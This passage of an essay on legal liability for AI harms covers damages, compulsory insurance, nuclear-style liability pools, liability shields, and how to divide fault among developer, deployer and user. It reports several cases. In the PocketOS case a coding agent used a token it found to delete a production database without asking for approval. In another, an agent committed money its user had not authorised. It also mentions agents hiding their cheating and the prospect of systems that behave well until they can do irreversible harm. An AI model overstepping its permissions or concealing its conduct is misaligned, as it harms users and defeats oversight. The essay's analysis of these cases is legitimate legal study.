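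Legislators would have to change the damages for death as well. In almost every state, relatives can sue for what they lost, but nobody can recover damages for what the victim's life was worth to the victim. If courts applied this rule literally, the damages for a quick and painless human extinction would be zero, because no relatives would survive to lose anything. Weil doubts that a court would go that far, but thinks the rule would lead juries to undervalue catastrophes in which most of the harm is deaths.

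### Estimating the chance of catastrophe

Nobody can reliably tell a one-in-a-million risk from one ten times larger or smaller. With the other numbers unchanged, a risk of one in 10 million gives an award of $1 billion, and a risk of one in 100,000 gives $100 billion. Weil suggests that testers list the ways a system could cause a catastrophe. For each one, they would estimate the chance that the system is capable of it and the chance that the system would do it if capable. The sum across the list would be a minimum figure for N, since the testers will have missed some dangers.

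He admits that the estimates will be rough, but says juries only need to be right on average, because developers respond to what they expect to pay. He adds that regulators need to know even more, since they must judge both how large a risk is and what to do about it. That is a good reply to anyone who would replace liability with detailed rules, but being right on average isn't enough when the defendant's money is limited. Suppose a jury is equally likely to award $1 billion or $19 billion, an average of $10 billion. A company worth $10 billion would pay an average of only $5.5 billion, because it would pay the smaller award in full but could pay only $10 billion of the larger one.

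Trout (2024) also objects, in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, that a developer learns very little about what to fix from an unpredictable award for a loosely related harm. The developer may therefore decide that good lawyers are a safer investment than safety research.

### Catastrophes without a warning

A developer pays Weil's punitive damages only if a smaller harm comes first. The most dangerous system might not provide one, because it might behave well until it could do something irreversible, or do harm so skillfully that nobody traced it. Weil answers that the damages can work if developers merely expect a smaller harm, and that one such case may be enough. He expects some systems to try something ambitious and fail, and others to pursue only their immediate task without trying to avoid getting caught. The incidents of 2026 partly support him, because the agents left plenty of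 evidence, though OpenAI's agents also spent days hiding their cheating.

A developer might also train its system to avoid embarrassing small failures without reducing the large risk. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that this is a real problem and says it is why the formula should put heavy weight on how closely the small failures are connected to the large risk. This helps only if some harms small enough for the developer to pay for still occur, since otherwise it pays nothing. Weil concedes that where near misses are unlikely, governments will need other tools.

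The rarer the warning, the larger the award has to be, so the company may again be unable to pay it. In the worked example, the award equals the whole value of a $10 billion company. If the chance of a warning were one in 10,000, the award would be $100 billion and the company could pay only a tenth of it. If the chance were one in two, the award would be $20 million. Weil's proposal therefore works well for dangers that usually produce early warnings and badly for those that seldom do. For awards that exceed a company's assets, he proposes compulsory insurance.

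### Compulsory insurance

Many places already require drivers to carry liability insurance, so that people they injure can collect even if the driver has no savings. Weil would require the same of companies that train or deploy advanced AI. A regulator would set the amount of cover by estimating the worst harm a system could do. The developer could deploy the system if it found an insurer willing to sell that cover at a price it could afford. Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk in which Weil still recommended requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities.

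Insurance also helps with developers who believe the danger is imaginary. The threat of damages will not worry them much, but they would have to persuade an insurer that the risk is low, and insurers lose money if they underestimate risks. However, the insurer has to be able to observe how careful the developer is. Shavell showed in a later paper that compulsory insurance can make things worse if the insurer can't do this, because the company then pays the same premium however careful it is and no longer risks its own money.

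The available insurance is also limited, to about $10 billion per policy as Weil understood it in 2024. At $10 million per life, close to the figure American regulators use, that would pay for 1,000 deaths. He would start with a low ceiling, raise it for any developer that managed to buy more cover, and use punitive damages to address harm above it. But many states, including California and New York, do not let insurers pay punitive damages, so insurance and punitive damages would work together as he proposes only if legislators also changed that rule.

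Weil and colleagues think the case for compulsory insurance is stronger for agents than for driverless cars. A carmaker's losses are fairly steady and it can often pay them itself, while an agent developer may have years of small claims and then an enormous one. They warn that it would be hard to make dangerous users buy insurance, especially when they run models on their own machines.

### The nuclear precedent

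Congress faced much the same problem with nuclear power. It opened the industry to private companies in 1954, but uncertainty about liability kept many of them away. According to the Department of Energy (2021), Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because companies might withdraw, and intended it partly to guarantee money for victims of an unlikely but enormous accident.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes three layers of cover for nuclear accidents under the Price-Anderson Act. Ordinary insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry as a whole pays roughly the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for anything beyond that. The government layer is less certain than the other two, because the Act leaves Congress to decide how to compensate victims once those run out. Operators are not liable for harm beyond the first two layers, as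 *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes in recommending nuclear power as the closest model for frontier AI.

The first layer has worked fairly well. A pool called American Nuclear Insurers inspects each site and adds a surcharge for poor engineering. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that these surcharges correlate with the findings of the government's nuclear regulator and with a mostly private industry safety index. But this evidence covers only the risks that insurers bear. Policy limits protect them from the worst accidents, and nobody has shown that they can price the risk of a meltdown.

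In the second layer, every operator pays for an accident at anyone's reactor, so each has a reason to care how the others behave. Operators owe up to about $140 million for each of just under 100 reactors, or about $13 billion in total. If five AI developers split that amount equally, each would owe $2.6 billion, and a disaster large enough to exhaust the fund might also ruin the companies paying into it.

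Reactor accidents are also easier to identify than AI incidents, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an AI incident. A release of radiation happens at a known site with a known operator, but an agent's error might spread through thousands of businesses that use the same model. Their insurers would argue about whether this was one event or thousands.

### Trout's fee

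Cristian Trout accepts the nuclear model but thinks the government priced its coverage badly. For decades it charged operators a fee based on a plant's maximum power output, so running a plant more safely did not lower the fee. He would make developers of the largest AI models strictly and exclusively liable, have the government cover their uninsurable risks, and charge them a fee for each training run based on expert estimates of the danger.

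To get honest estimates, he would use a survey method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and the method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. In theory, honest answers earn the highest reward if people believe that enough others are honest. The survey would include developers because they know the most about their own systems, but the government could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. The fees would help fund safety research, with more public money going to projects that several developers chose to support.

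For the system in the worked example, Trout's fee would be $10 million, the same as the expected cost of Weil's punitive damages. But the developer would pay it before training, whether or not a warning case ever happened. The fee avoids the limits on punitive damages, the problem of catastrophes without warning and most of the problem of limited assets. Almost any company that can train such a model can find $10 million, while $10 billion might bankrupt it.

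Weil objects to taxes of this kind because nobody can tell beforehand how dangerous a system is. A tax on size treats careful and reckless developers alike, whereas an accident provides evidence about the particular system. If governments could measure the danger in advance, he says, they could decide whether to allow the system. Trout's survey only partly answers this objection, because rewarding experts for honesty does not make them correct, and he acknowledges that the method needs more testing. Still, Weil's juries would have to estimate the same probability, and knowing the outcome would make that harder. Trout's plan is better for dangers that come without warning, while Weil's is better at distinguishing between developers after an accident. A legislature could adopt both as long as it deducted the fee from any later award.

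Neither plan would compensate anyone for the worst outcomes. Trout notes that governments could not pay damages for extinction either, so for that risk the fee's only purpose is to change what developers do.

### Money posted in advance

Requiring a company to set money aside is a simpler way to make sure it can pay. Mining companies in the United States often have to post a bond before they dig, so that the state can restore the land if they go bankrupt. The same rule would suit a small business that runs AI booking agents. If it deposited $200,000 that could otherwise have earned 5%, the guarantee would cost it $10,000 a year.

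An asset requirement becomes extremely expensive for catastrophes. The company in the opening example would have to find another $90 billion to cover the full harm. At 5%, that would cost $4.5 billion a year, to guard against an expected harm of $100 million. Insurance is cheaper because one pool of capital can cover many risks that are unlikely to cause losses at the same time. Shavell also pointed out that an asset requirement excludes companies that are careful but not rich.

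Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, observes that agents have no assets to seize and suggests that they stake their reputation, recorded on a blockchain, as collateral. Software would hold payments in escrow until the work is done. Escrow protects the agent's customer, but neither it nor the agent's loss of reputation compensates a third party whose cargo spoils.

### Insurers' exclusions

Some insurers were withdrawing voluntary cover for AI risks while scholars were designing compulsory cover. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for almost any claim connected with AI, for use in several types of business policy. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for much of the American industry, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Trout (2026) reports in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that other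 insurers, including startups, have begun to sell cover for the risks that established insurers exclude.

Insurance exclusions for AI agents probably matter most to ordinary businesses. A freight company may assume that its general policy covers whatever its AI booking agent does, and find out that it doesn't when a rival sues. Without cover, a company may be unable to pay damages of even a few million dollars, far less than a catastrophe would cause. An insurer that refuses to cover agents also loses the chance to inspect them and charge more for the dangerous ones.

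Insurers have good reason to be nervous about AI agents, because thousands of businesses may run agents built on the same model, and a single flaw could produce all their claims in the same week. Car crashes, by contrast, are mostly independent, so one driver's bad year has little effect on an insurer's total losses. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism for a similar reason, and Congress agreed to pay part of any very large loss. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* and *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* both recommend a public backstop for AI. The government would probably end up paying for a disaster anyway, and if it commits itself in advance, it can demand premiums and security measures in return.

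### Caps and shields

A cap on damages lowers liability only for the largest harms. The European Parliament's 2020 proposal had caps, and so does the Price-Anderson Act. R Street's *R Sheet On Price-Anderson* puts the limit for a nuclear accident at $13.9 billion. The usual defense of caps is that no insurer will cover an unlimited risk and no company will invest without insurance. The Supreme Court upheld the nuclear cap in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978) partly because victims received an assured fund and an easier claim in exchange. The cap weakened deterrence, but a powerful regulator was already telling operators how to run their plants.

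The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill numbered SB 3444, would go much further than a cap by exempting the developer of a frontier model from all liability for "critical harms" unless the developer caused them intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. It must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from what is essentially a rogue agent, a model that acts without meaningful human intervention and does something that would be a crime if a human did it.

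To qualify, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on its tests. The protocol needs to include only a high-level summary of the developer's methods, and the bill sets no minimum standard for them. The developer could skip both documents if it did not reasonably foresee that the model would differ materially in capability or risk from one it had already evaluated. The bill does not require insurance or a fund for victims.

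The thresholds are almost the same as in the Future of Life Institute's model bill, but crossing them ends a careless developer's liability instead of making it strict. If damages were $10 million per death, a careless developer whose agent killed 99 people could owe $990 million, but the developer would owe nothing if the agent killed 100.

OpenAI supported SB 3444. Wired, quoted in Miller's *It's just a bill* (2026), described this as a shift for a company that had mostly opposed bills making AI labs liable, and cited policy experts who considered the bill more extreme than anything OpenAI had backed before. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* reports that critics called the bill unusually permissive.

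A reasonable argument for some kind of liability shield is that no developer could pay for a true catastrophe, so the right to sue for one is worth less than it seems, and the public might do better to exchange it for disclosure and testing. Developers would also welcome a single standard. The bill allows for this by accepting certain European or federal commitments from a developer with a similar protocol, and by lapsing if the federal government passes overlapping rules. *Litigating Catastrophe* adds that lawsuits can increase catastrophic risk when they target people trying to reduce it, or when a regulatory scheme already deals with the danger. But it finds that litigation helps when there is no such scheme and the defendant created the risk, which is much closer to a frontier developer's position.

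The argument from inability to pay fails for most of the harms SB 3444 covers. Many companies could pay $1 billion, and those that build frontier models spend such sums on computing. For harms of that size, the shield would remove a threat of liability that still deters developers. For larger harms, a developer that can pay only a tenth of the damage still stands to lose that tenth. Price-Anderson took away part of the victims' claim but gave them a fund, whereas SB 3444 would have developers publish a document online without creating a fund for victims.

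The bill missed its committee deadlines, and the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, its last recorded action (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). Illinois took a different approach in SB 315, which requires yearly independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices (Edinger, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it that summer. Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed it (Zimmermann, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, 2026).

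## Dividing liability between developer, deployer and user

Most harm that agents do will cost far less than a catastrophe, and at least one of the companies involved will usually be able to pay for it. Deciding which company owes the money will be harder, because an agent's mistake may pass through several companies' products before it hurts anyone. For example, four companies had a part in the loss of one small firm's database in April 2026.

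### The PocketOS loss

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On April 24, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task for the company. It was working in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it found credentials that did not match. Jer Crane, the company's founder, recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the cloud provider that hosted PocketOS's data. It looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and deleted the volume with a single request, which took nine seconds. This destroyed the live database and apparently the backups too, because Railway kept them in the same volume.

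The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of them, and he spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Some reports date the deletion to April 25, but Crane and the AI Incident Database both date it to April 24.

Railway later recovered everything. Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company also keeps disaster backups elsewhere, and that the deletion had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable. The lasting harm was therefore probably some days of disruption and emergency work. The figures below assume a $1 million loss. That sum and every share of it are illustrative, and nobody has proposed them for the real case.

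When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. It also listed the rules it had broken. This "confession" got a lot of attention, but the agent wrote it afterwards, so the request it sent to Railway is better evidence of what happened.

### What each company controlled

Anthropic trained the model, so it could influence how readily the agent took risky shortcuts, but it did not choose the task, store the token or decide what a deletion request would do. It had some warning. Its system card for Opus 4.6, published that February, described the model finding and using credentials that nobody had given it, in one case another person's GitHub token. In July 2025, an agent made by another company, Replit, had also deleted a customer's live database.

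Cursor wrote the instructions around the model and decided which actions needed a person's approval. According to Crane, Cursor's documentation advertised guardrails against actions that could "alter or destroy production environments". He adds that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged "a critical bug" in a mode meant to stop agents from changing anything until the user approves a plan. Crane does not claim that PocketOS was using that mode in April, but the admission shows that Cursor knew its restraints could fail.

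Railway decided how to handle deletion requests. A customer who deleted a volume on its dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a request sent by software took effect at once. On April 13, another customer reported deleting the wrong production volume with the same command (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that such deletions had no grace period, though the forum gives no exact date for the reply. Railway therefore had a report of the same failure 11 days before the agent repeated it. The earlier customer described the mistake as their own, so the danger did not depend on the use of AI.

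PocketOS chose the tools, stored the token where the agent could find it and relied on Railway's backups. Crane made the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data. He says Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens did exist, but the steps for creating one did not make the choice obvious, so PocketOS ended up with the broadest kind. If he is right, PocketOS made a mistake, but Railway had made it an easy one to make. PocketOS has a weaker case on the backups, because Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deleted them.

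### Comparative fault

In most American states, a jury that finds several parties careless assigns each a percentage of the fault and the victim's own percentage is deducted from the damages. A handful of states keep the older rule, under which a victim who was careless at all recovers nothing. California abandoned that rule in 1975 and now lets a victim who was 60% at fault collect 40% of the damages. Most states refuse any payment once the victim's share reaches half or, in some states, exceeds half. California's ban on blaming an AI's autonomy does not change how fault is divided, because defendants can still argue that somebody else was at fault.

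A jury would presumably consider how obvious the danger was to each company and how easily it could have prevented the loss. Railway does worst on that test because it already had a 48-hour delay on its dashboard and extended it to software requests within days of the incident. The rules of evidence would normally stop PocketOS from using the later change to prove carelessness, but not from citing the earlier dashboard delay.

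PocketOS could also have taken the cheap precaution of keeping a weekly copy of its database with another provider. Suppose this would have cost $600 a year. Under Learned Hand's formula, PocketOS should have paid for it if it reduced the yearly chance of a $1 million loss by more than 0.06 percentage points. A backup would probably meet that condition for any business that cannot operate without its database, whether or not it uses an AI agent.

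Cursor could have required approval for deletions. A simple filter could have caught the agent's request, which contained the word "volumeDelete", though Cursor might argue that an ordinary web request is harder to recognize than a command to erase a disk. It is hardest to say what precaution Anthropic should have taken. Anthropic could have trained the model to be more cautious, but nobody knows how to train away every bad shortcut, and a plaintiff would have to show that a reasonable developer would have done better.

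On these facts, a jury might put 40% of the fault on Railway, 25% each on Cursor and PocketOS, and 10% on Anthropic. PocketOS would bear $250,000 of its own loss and could claim the other $750,000 from the three defendants. Some states would let it collect the full $750,000 from one defendant, which would then have to recover the others' shares from them. In other states, each defendant owes only its own share, so PocketOS would lose whatever a bankrupt defendant could not pay.

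Another jury could easily reach different percentages from the same evidence, because there is no common unit for comparing a missing delay with a badly stored token. Proving what four companies knew would also be expensive. But comparative fault puts the largest share on the company with the cheapest fix. Law professor Anat Lior told Axios that frontier labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, though companies that host and deploy models may deserve a share. The PocketOS case looks like an exception, in which the lab is not best placed to bear primary responsibility.

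### Levels of autonomy

In Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), Soder, Smakman and colleagues propose starting from how much control the user had, using a five-level scale. An agent's level depends on how general its tasks are, who decides when and how it acts, and which outside systems it can reach. Agents at levels 1 and 2 do narrow tasks under substantial supervision, and liability stays largely with the user. At levels 3 and 4, responsibility begins to move to the developers and to the companies that build models into products. Agents at level 5 choose and carry out actions with minimal human involvement, so the companies behind them bear more of the liability.

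The scale is modelled on British law on self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat is not criminally responsible for how an approved car drives itself. The company behind the driving system is held responsible instead. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, an insurer pays the victim promptly and can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible for the crash.

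Dividing liability by level of autonomy works better for cars than for coding agents. The British government approves particular vehicles as self-driving, so people can know before a crash which rule applies. A car can also warn the person at the wheel before handing back control. Nobody approves a coding agent's level of autonomy, and a user can often change it in the settings.

The PocketOS agent's level is also unclear. PocketOS had given it a routine task in a test environment, with rules against destructive commands, which sounds like level 2 or 3. The agent then chose to delete something, searched for a credential and went ahead without asking, as a level 5 agent might. If a court used the level that the user had reason to expect, PocketOS would bear most of the loss. If it used the level at which the agent acted, most of the loss would fall on Cursor and Anthropic. The second approach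 is fairer, because PocketOS could not supervise a step it did not know the agent would take. A court that compromised on level 4 might assign $300,000 to PocketOS, $400,000 to Cursor and $300,000 to Anthropic.

Railway pays nothing under that division because the scale covers only developers and users, and Railway neither built the agent nor used it. A method that assigns no liability to the company that could have taken the cheapest precaution will do little to prevent similar losses.

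The scale might also reward users for giving up control, since a user who switches off every request for approval would owe less. The 2018 Act limits this problem for cars, because the person in charge cannot recover from the insurer if the accident was wholly due to their own negligence in letting the car drive itself at the wrong time. Courts could similarly judge a user by the level of autonomy that a careful person would have allowed for the task. Developers, by contrast, are tempted to make the agent ask for approval constantly so that a human approver takes the blame.

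### Who planned and who permitted

Yiheng Yao's framework in *Acting with AI* classifies the harmful step instead of the whole agent. It draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who explained joint action in terms of plans that fit together. When two people paint a house together, each plans on the other doing their part and adjusts as the other works. Yao does not believe that AI agents really share plans with people, but users often act as if the agents did, and check less than they should.

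A court would use the agent's log to answer four questions. Did a person set an overall goal? Does a chain of means and ends connect that goal to the harmful one? Did the harmful step fall within the agent's permissions? Did the agent skip a confirmation that Yao's standard of care would have required?

Yao's example of an agent pursuing an approved goal by unauthorized means comes from March 2026 press reports. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs without his approval. Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, who receives a goal and chooses the methods. The user would not automatically be liable for those methods. Liability would fall on the companies that let the agent make such a commitment unchecked, but the user would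 share the fault if he had knowingly given it authority to sign contracts.

The result changes if the agent replaces the user's goal with another, as when a companion chatbot gradually starts encouraging self-harm unprompted. Yao likens this to a "frolic", the legal term for when an employee abandons the job to do something else. The user is then not liable, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design. In a third kind of case, the human carries out the AI's advice. Lawyers who file a brief full of invented citations should bear most of the blame if the software had warned them to check, but the developer may be partly liable if the software presented the citations as real.

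At PocketOS, a human set the goal, and the agent made a dangerous deletion without permission or confirmation. It is unclear whether the deletion was a means to the assigned task. Crane describes it as an attempt to fix a mismatch the agent encountered while working. Abdelwahab writes that the agent saw deletion as a step toward fixing "something unrelated". If the log supports Crane's account, the contractor comparison applies, and a court might hold Cursor liable for $550,000, Railway for $250,000 as the provider of a dangerous tool, and Anthropic and PocketOS for $100,000 each. If the agent had instead taken up a new goal, PocketOS would owe nothing, and the whole loss could fall on the companies that built the agent.

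The questions are useful because they direct a court to particular evidence, but the distinction between using a bad means and pursuing a new goal is too fine to justify such different results. An agent that deletes a database to get past an obstacle has arguably done both.

The contractor comparison causes the same problem here as in vicarious liability, because a user who delegated more would owe strangers less. This matters little in PocketOS's own claim, because PocketOS is the main victim, but it would matter a great deal to a rental business that wanted to sue PocketOS.

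### The manufacturer's residual share

Alice Guerra, Francesco Parisi and Daniel Pi modeled a different rule in *Liability for Robots II* (2022). The operator and the victim pay for accidents caused by their own negligence, and the manufacturer pays for the rest. Guerra, Parisi and Pi assume that people respond to the costs they expect to bear and that courts can tell who took proper care. Operators and victims then take proper care because it is cheaper than paying for accidents. The manufacturer pays for the accidents that still happen, and only the manufacturer can reduce them by designing a safer machine.

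Suppose customers run an agent five million times a year, always carefully, and two runs in every million still each cause a $1 million loss. The losses total $10 million a year. The manufacturer could halve them for $3 million a year. Under ordinary negligence it may have no financial reason to do so, because the losses fall on victims, who cannot redesign the agent. Under the residual rule it saves $5 million by spending $3 million. The remaining liability is $1 per run, and if the manufacturer adds that to the price, customers will skip runs that are not worth the extra dollar. Guerra, Parisi and Pi call this the percolation of liability into prices. They conclude that the rule produces the right amount of care, research and use, and that safer robots become cheaper than unsafe ones.

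The last step depends on how the manufacturer charges. A fee for each run passes the cost on to customers as intended. With a flat monthly subscription, an extra run costs them nothing, so they have no reason to cut back on the least valuable runs.

A bigger problem is that real accidents seldom involve careful humans, whereas in the model negligent accidents don't happen because nobody finds negligence worthwhile. In the PocketOS case, a court could reasonably decide that both PocketOS and Railway had been careless. If it counted Railway as an operator and divided the loss between the two in the same proportion as before, Railway would bear about $615,000 and PocketOS about $385,000, while Anthropic and Cursor would pay nothing. If the court found neither careless, the manufacturer would owe the full $1 million. A small disagreement about how a customer should store a token could therefore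 decide who bears the entire loss. Manufacturers would have good reason to look for a human mistake because they would usually find one.

The liability model also has only one manufacturer. Cursor is the natural candidate for that role because it sold the finished agent, but it may have had little ability to change how Claude behaves. If the fault lay in Claude, a court would have to let Cursor recover its losses from Anthropic.

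| Method (illustrative shares of $1 million) | Anthropic | Cursor | Railway | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative fault | $100,000 | $250,000 | $400,000 | $250,000 |
| Autonomy, at level 4 | $300,000 | $400,000 | $0 | $300,000 |
| Interaction, deletion as a means to the task | $100,000 | $550,000 | $250,000 | $100,000 |
| Residual rule, PocketOS and Railway careless | $0 | $0 | $615,000 | $385,000 |
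| Residual rule, nobody careless | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |

Comparative fault is the best starting point for a case like this, mainly because it can apply to everyone who could have prevented the loss. The level of autonomy and the answers to Yao's questions can then help show how much control each party had. The residual rule is most useful where nobody was careless, since there is no fault to divide.

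### What outsiders can claim

The rental businesses lost bookings too. They had contracts with PocketOS but had not chosen Cursor, and a rental customer left without a car had even less to do with that choice. Both groups would have to wait while four companies argued over their shares of the liability. It would be simpler for them to claim from the company they had dealt with.

Schneier (2026) supports that approach in *AI and Liability*. He thinks the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it, because companies could otherwise escape liability by replacing employees with software. When a customer sued Air Canada over a refund policy its chatbot had invented, the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and lost.

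On May 28, 2026, the Munich Regional Court rejected another common defense, that users can check what an AI tells them. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries it shows with its search results, had linked two Munich publishing companies to subscription scams, although none of the cited sources made that connection. The court ordered Google to stop repeating most of the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. The headnotes to the judgment, LG München I (2026), classify the summaries as Google's own content. Google therefore could not rely on the rules that protect search engines, which normally become liable only after someone notifies them of an obvious violation.

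Google argued that informed users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that the court rejected this argument. German press law protects people from false statements that a casual reader may take at face value, even if some research would have disproved them. The AI summary also gave no sign that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would lose much of its usefulness if people had to check every link. It was also concerned that the publishers would have no adequate remedy if Google were not liable, since they could not sue the cited websites for claims those sites had never made.

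In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) takes the Munich ruling to mean that a company is responsible for a system it controls even if it cannot foresee every output. He notes that courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have moved in the same direction, and he expects the principle to reach any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public. That may well happen, but the Munich decision was an interim injunction about false statements and awarded no damages. So (2026) reported in June, in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, that Google was set to appeal.

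The reasoning about checking applies to agents in one respect. The publishers were not the users and had no chance to check the summary before others read it. Similarly, PocketOS's failure to check its token is a reason to reduce PocketOS's own damages, but not to reject a rental business's claim.

Outsiders could therefore claim their full loss from the deployer, which would then recover the other companies' shares under comparative fault. The 2018 British Act works similarly, except that an insurer pays first. The insurer is important because PocketOS is a small company that could go bankrupt if it had to pay everyone before collecting from much larger suppliers.

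### Contracts that move the loss

These shares apply only if no contract changes them. Software companies usually sell their products "as is" and limit their liability to roughly what the customer paid over the previous year. Suppose PocketOS paid Railway $12,000 a year and Cursor $6,000, and both contracts had such a limit. PocketOS could then collect $18,000 from the two companies, instead of the $650,000 that comparative fault would assign to them.

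If PocketOS used Claude only through Cursor, it may have no contract with Anthropic, and so no contractual limit on that claim. But the usual restrictions on negligence claims for purely financial loss could then bar the claim entirely.

American courts usually enforce these limits between businesses. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), California's Supreme Court held that a contract cannot limit damages for willful injury, but nobody willfully injured PocketOS. None of the four companies looks clearly reckless either, which is the standard Hawley described for his bill with Murphy.

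A liability limit in Cursor's contract with PocketOS does not bind a rental business that never signed it. Suppliers can protect themselves with an indemnity, a clause in which the customer promises to repay the supplier for other people's claims. The rental business then collects from Cursor, and Cursor bills PocketOS.

The argument for letting companies divide liability by contract is that a $20 subscription cannot cover million-dollar losses, and that a customer knows better than its supplier how much its data is worth. This is a good argument for a large bank that negotiates its terms, but a poor one for a small business that clicks "accept". Interface notes that unequal bargaining power often leaves the companies further down the chain with most of the legal burden. Limits on liability also weaken every method in the table, because a supplier whose liability stops at $12,000 has little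 reason to fix a danger that could cause million-dollar losses.

### Open models, several agents and missing logs

If the agent had run on an open-weight model, the victim might have been unable to sue the model's developer, which could be anonymous, bankrupt or beyond the reach of an American court. In states where each defendant owes only its own share, the victim would lose the developer's 10%. The victim would lose more under methods that shift liability to the developer. If the residual rule assigned an accident to a developer that nobody could find, the victim would bear the full loss.

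The obvious solution is to treat a company that builds a product around an open model as the model's manufacturer. The EU's new product liability directive does something similar. It holds importers liable when the manufacturer is outside the EU, and it treats a company that substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer. A company that chose a free model would then take on liability that the developer of another model might have carried, and could compare the full costs of the two models. This doesn't help when the person running the model is a hobbyist with no money.

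Several agents acting together create a different problem. Suppose Cursor's agent had asked another company's agent to delete the volume, and that agent had treated the request as authorized and complied. Each company would blame the other's agent. Tort law dealt with a similar problem in *Summers v. Tice* (1948), in which two hunters carelessly fired toward a third and nobody could tell whose shot had hit him in the eye. California's Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that the shot was not his, with both liable if neither could. That rule works for two careless companies but is much less attractive with 50 agents from 50 companies, most of which behaved sensibly. If many of those agents run on one developer's model, however, suing that developer may be the most practical option.

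Every method of dividing liability also needs a record of what the agent did. Anthropic, Cursor, Railway and PocketOS may each hold only part of it, and a customer usually has the smallest part. Yao would require the company that controls the logging to preserve prompts, approvals, permissions and actions in a form that shows any tampering. If the log was missing or selective, a court could hold that against the company or shift the burden of proof to it. This rule should apply only to the company that controlled the log, so that neither PocketOS nor Railway loses because Cursor failed to keep a log or deleted it.

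### The AI LEAD Act and the White House

Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act on September 29, 2025, according to AI Standard of Care's *AI Product Liability*. The bill would classify AI systems as products under federal law. Its definition of an AI system would cover almost any software that uses algorithms or models to make or support predictions, recommendations, decisions or actions. Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product and unreasonably dangerous defects. A deployer would take on a developer's liability if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it.

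In the PocketOS case, Anthropic would count as a developer, and Cursor probably would too, because it built a product around the model. PocketOS did neither of the things that make a deployer liable. Railway's deletion command does not predict or learn, so the bill would probably not cover it, and PocketOS would have to sue Railway under ordinary law. The bill would, however, stop developers from using contracts to waive deployers' rights or limit liability unreasonably. Foreign developers would also have to name someone in the United States to receive lawsuits, which might make some makers of open models easier to reach. Like Hawley's bill with Murphy, the bill will lapse unless the current Congress passes it.

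The Trump administration has said that existing law is enough. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, Bloomberg, October 14, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks support holding developers financially responsible under current liability rules instead of writing new ones. Trump said the Justice Department should step in if models got out of hand. On October 9 his AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy the harm, but it did not say what would happen if they failed to.

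Legal experts told Bloomberg that current cybersecurity and product liability laws might be too weak to deal with harm caused by AI agents. Few precedents establish who pays for an agent's mistakes or how careful a developer must be. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security said it was also unsettled whether users share responsibility for what they tell models to do. A company therefore cannot find out from the policy what its share of a loss like PocketOS's would be.

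The administration had also tried to narrow developers' liability a few months earlier. *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (Tran, 2026) reports that its March framework recommended that states not hold developers liable when third parties use their models unlawfully. This would probably make no difference to PocketOS, because nobody there was using Claude for anything unlawful. It could matter a lot when an agent breaks into a computer while following a user's vague instruction, because the developer would call the break-in the user's unlawful use, while the user would say the agent chose to do it. American tort law is mostly state law, so a federal policy of relying on existing liability depends on the same state courts and legislatures that the framework would restrain.

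## Oversight before harm and the objection that it is paternalistic

Courts can make a company pay only after its agent has hurt someone. Oversight applies earlier, by requiring a person to approve an action, limiting what an agent can reach, or giving officials the power to stop a model. Societies often use both. For example, people need a license to drive and have to pay for the damage if they cause a crash through carelessness.

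### Choosing between lawsuits and rules

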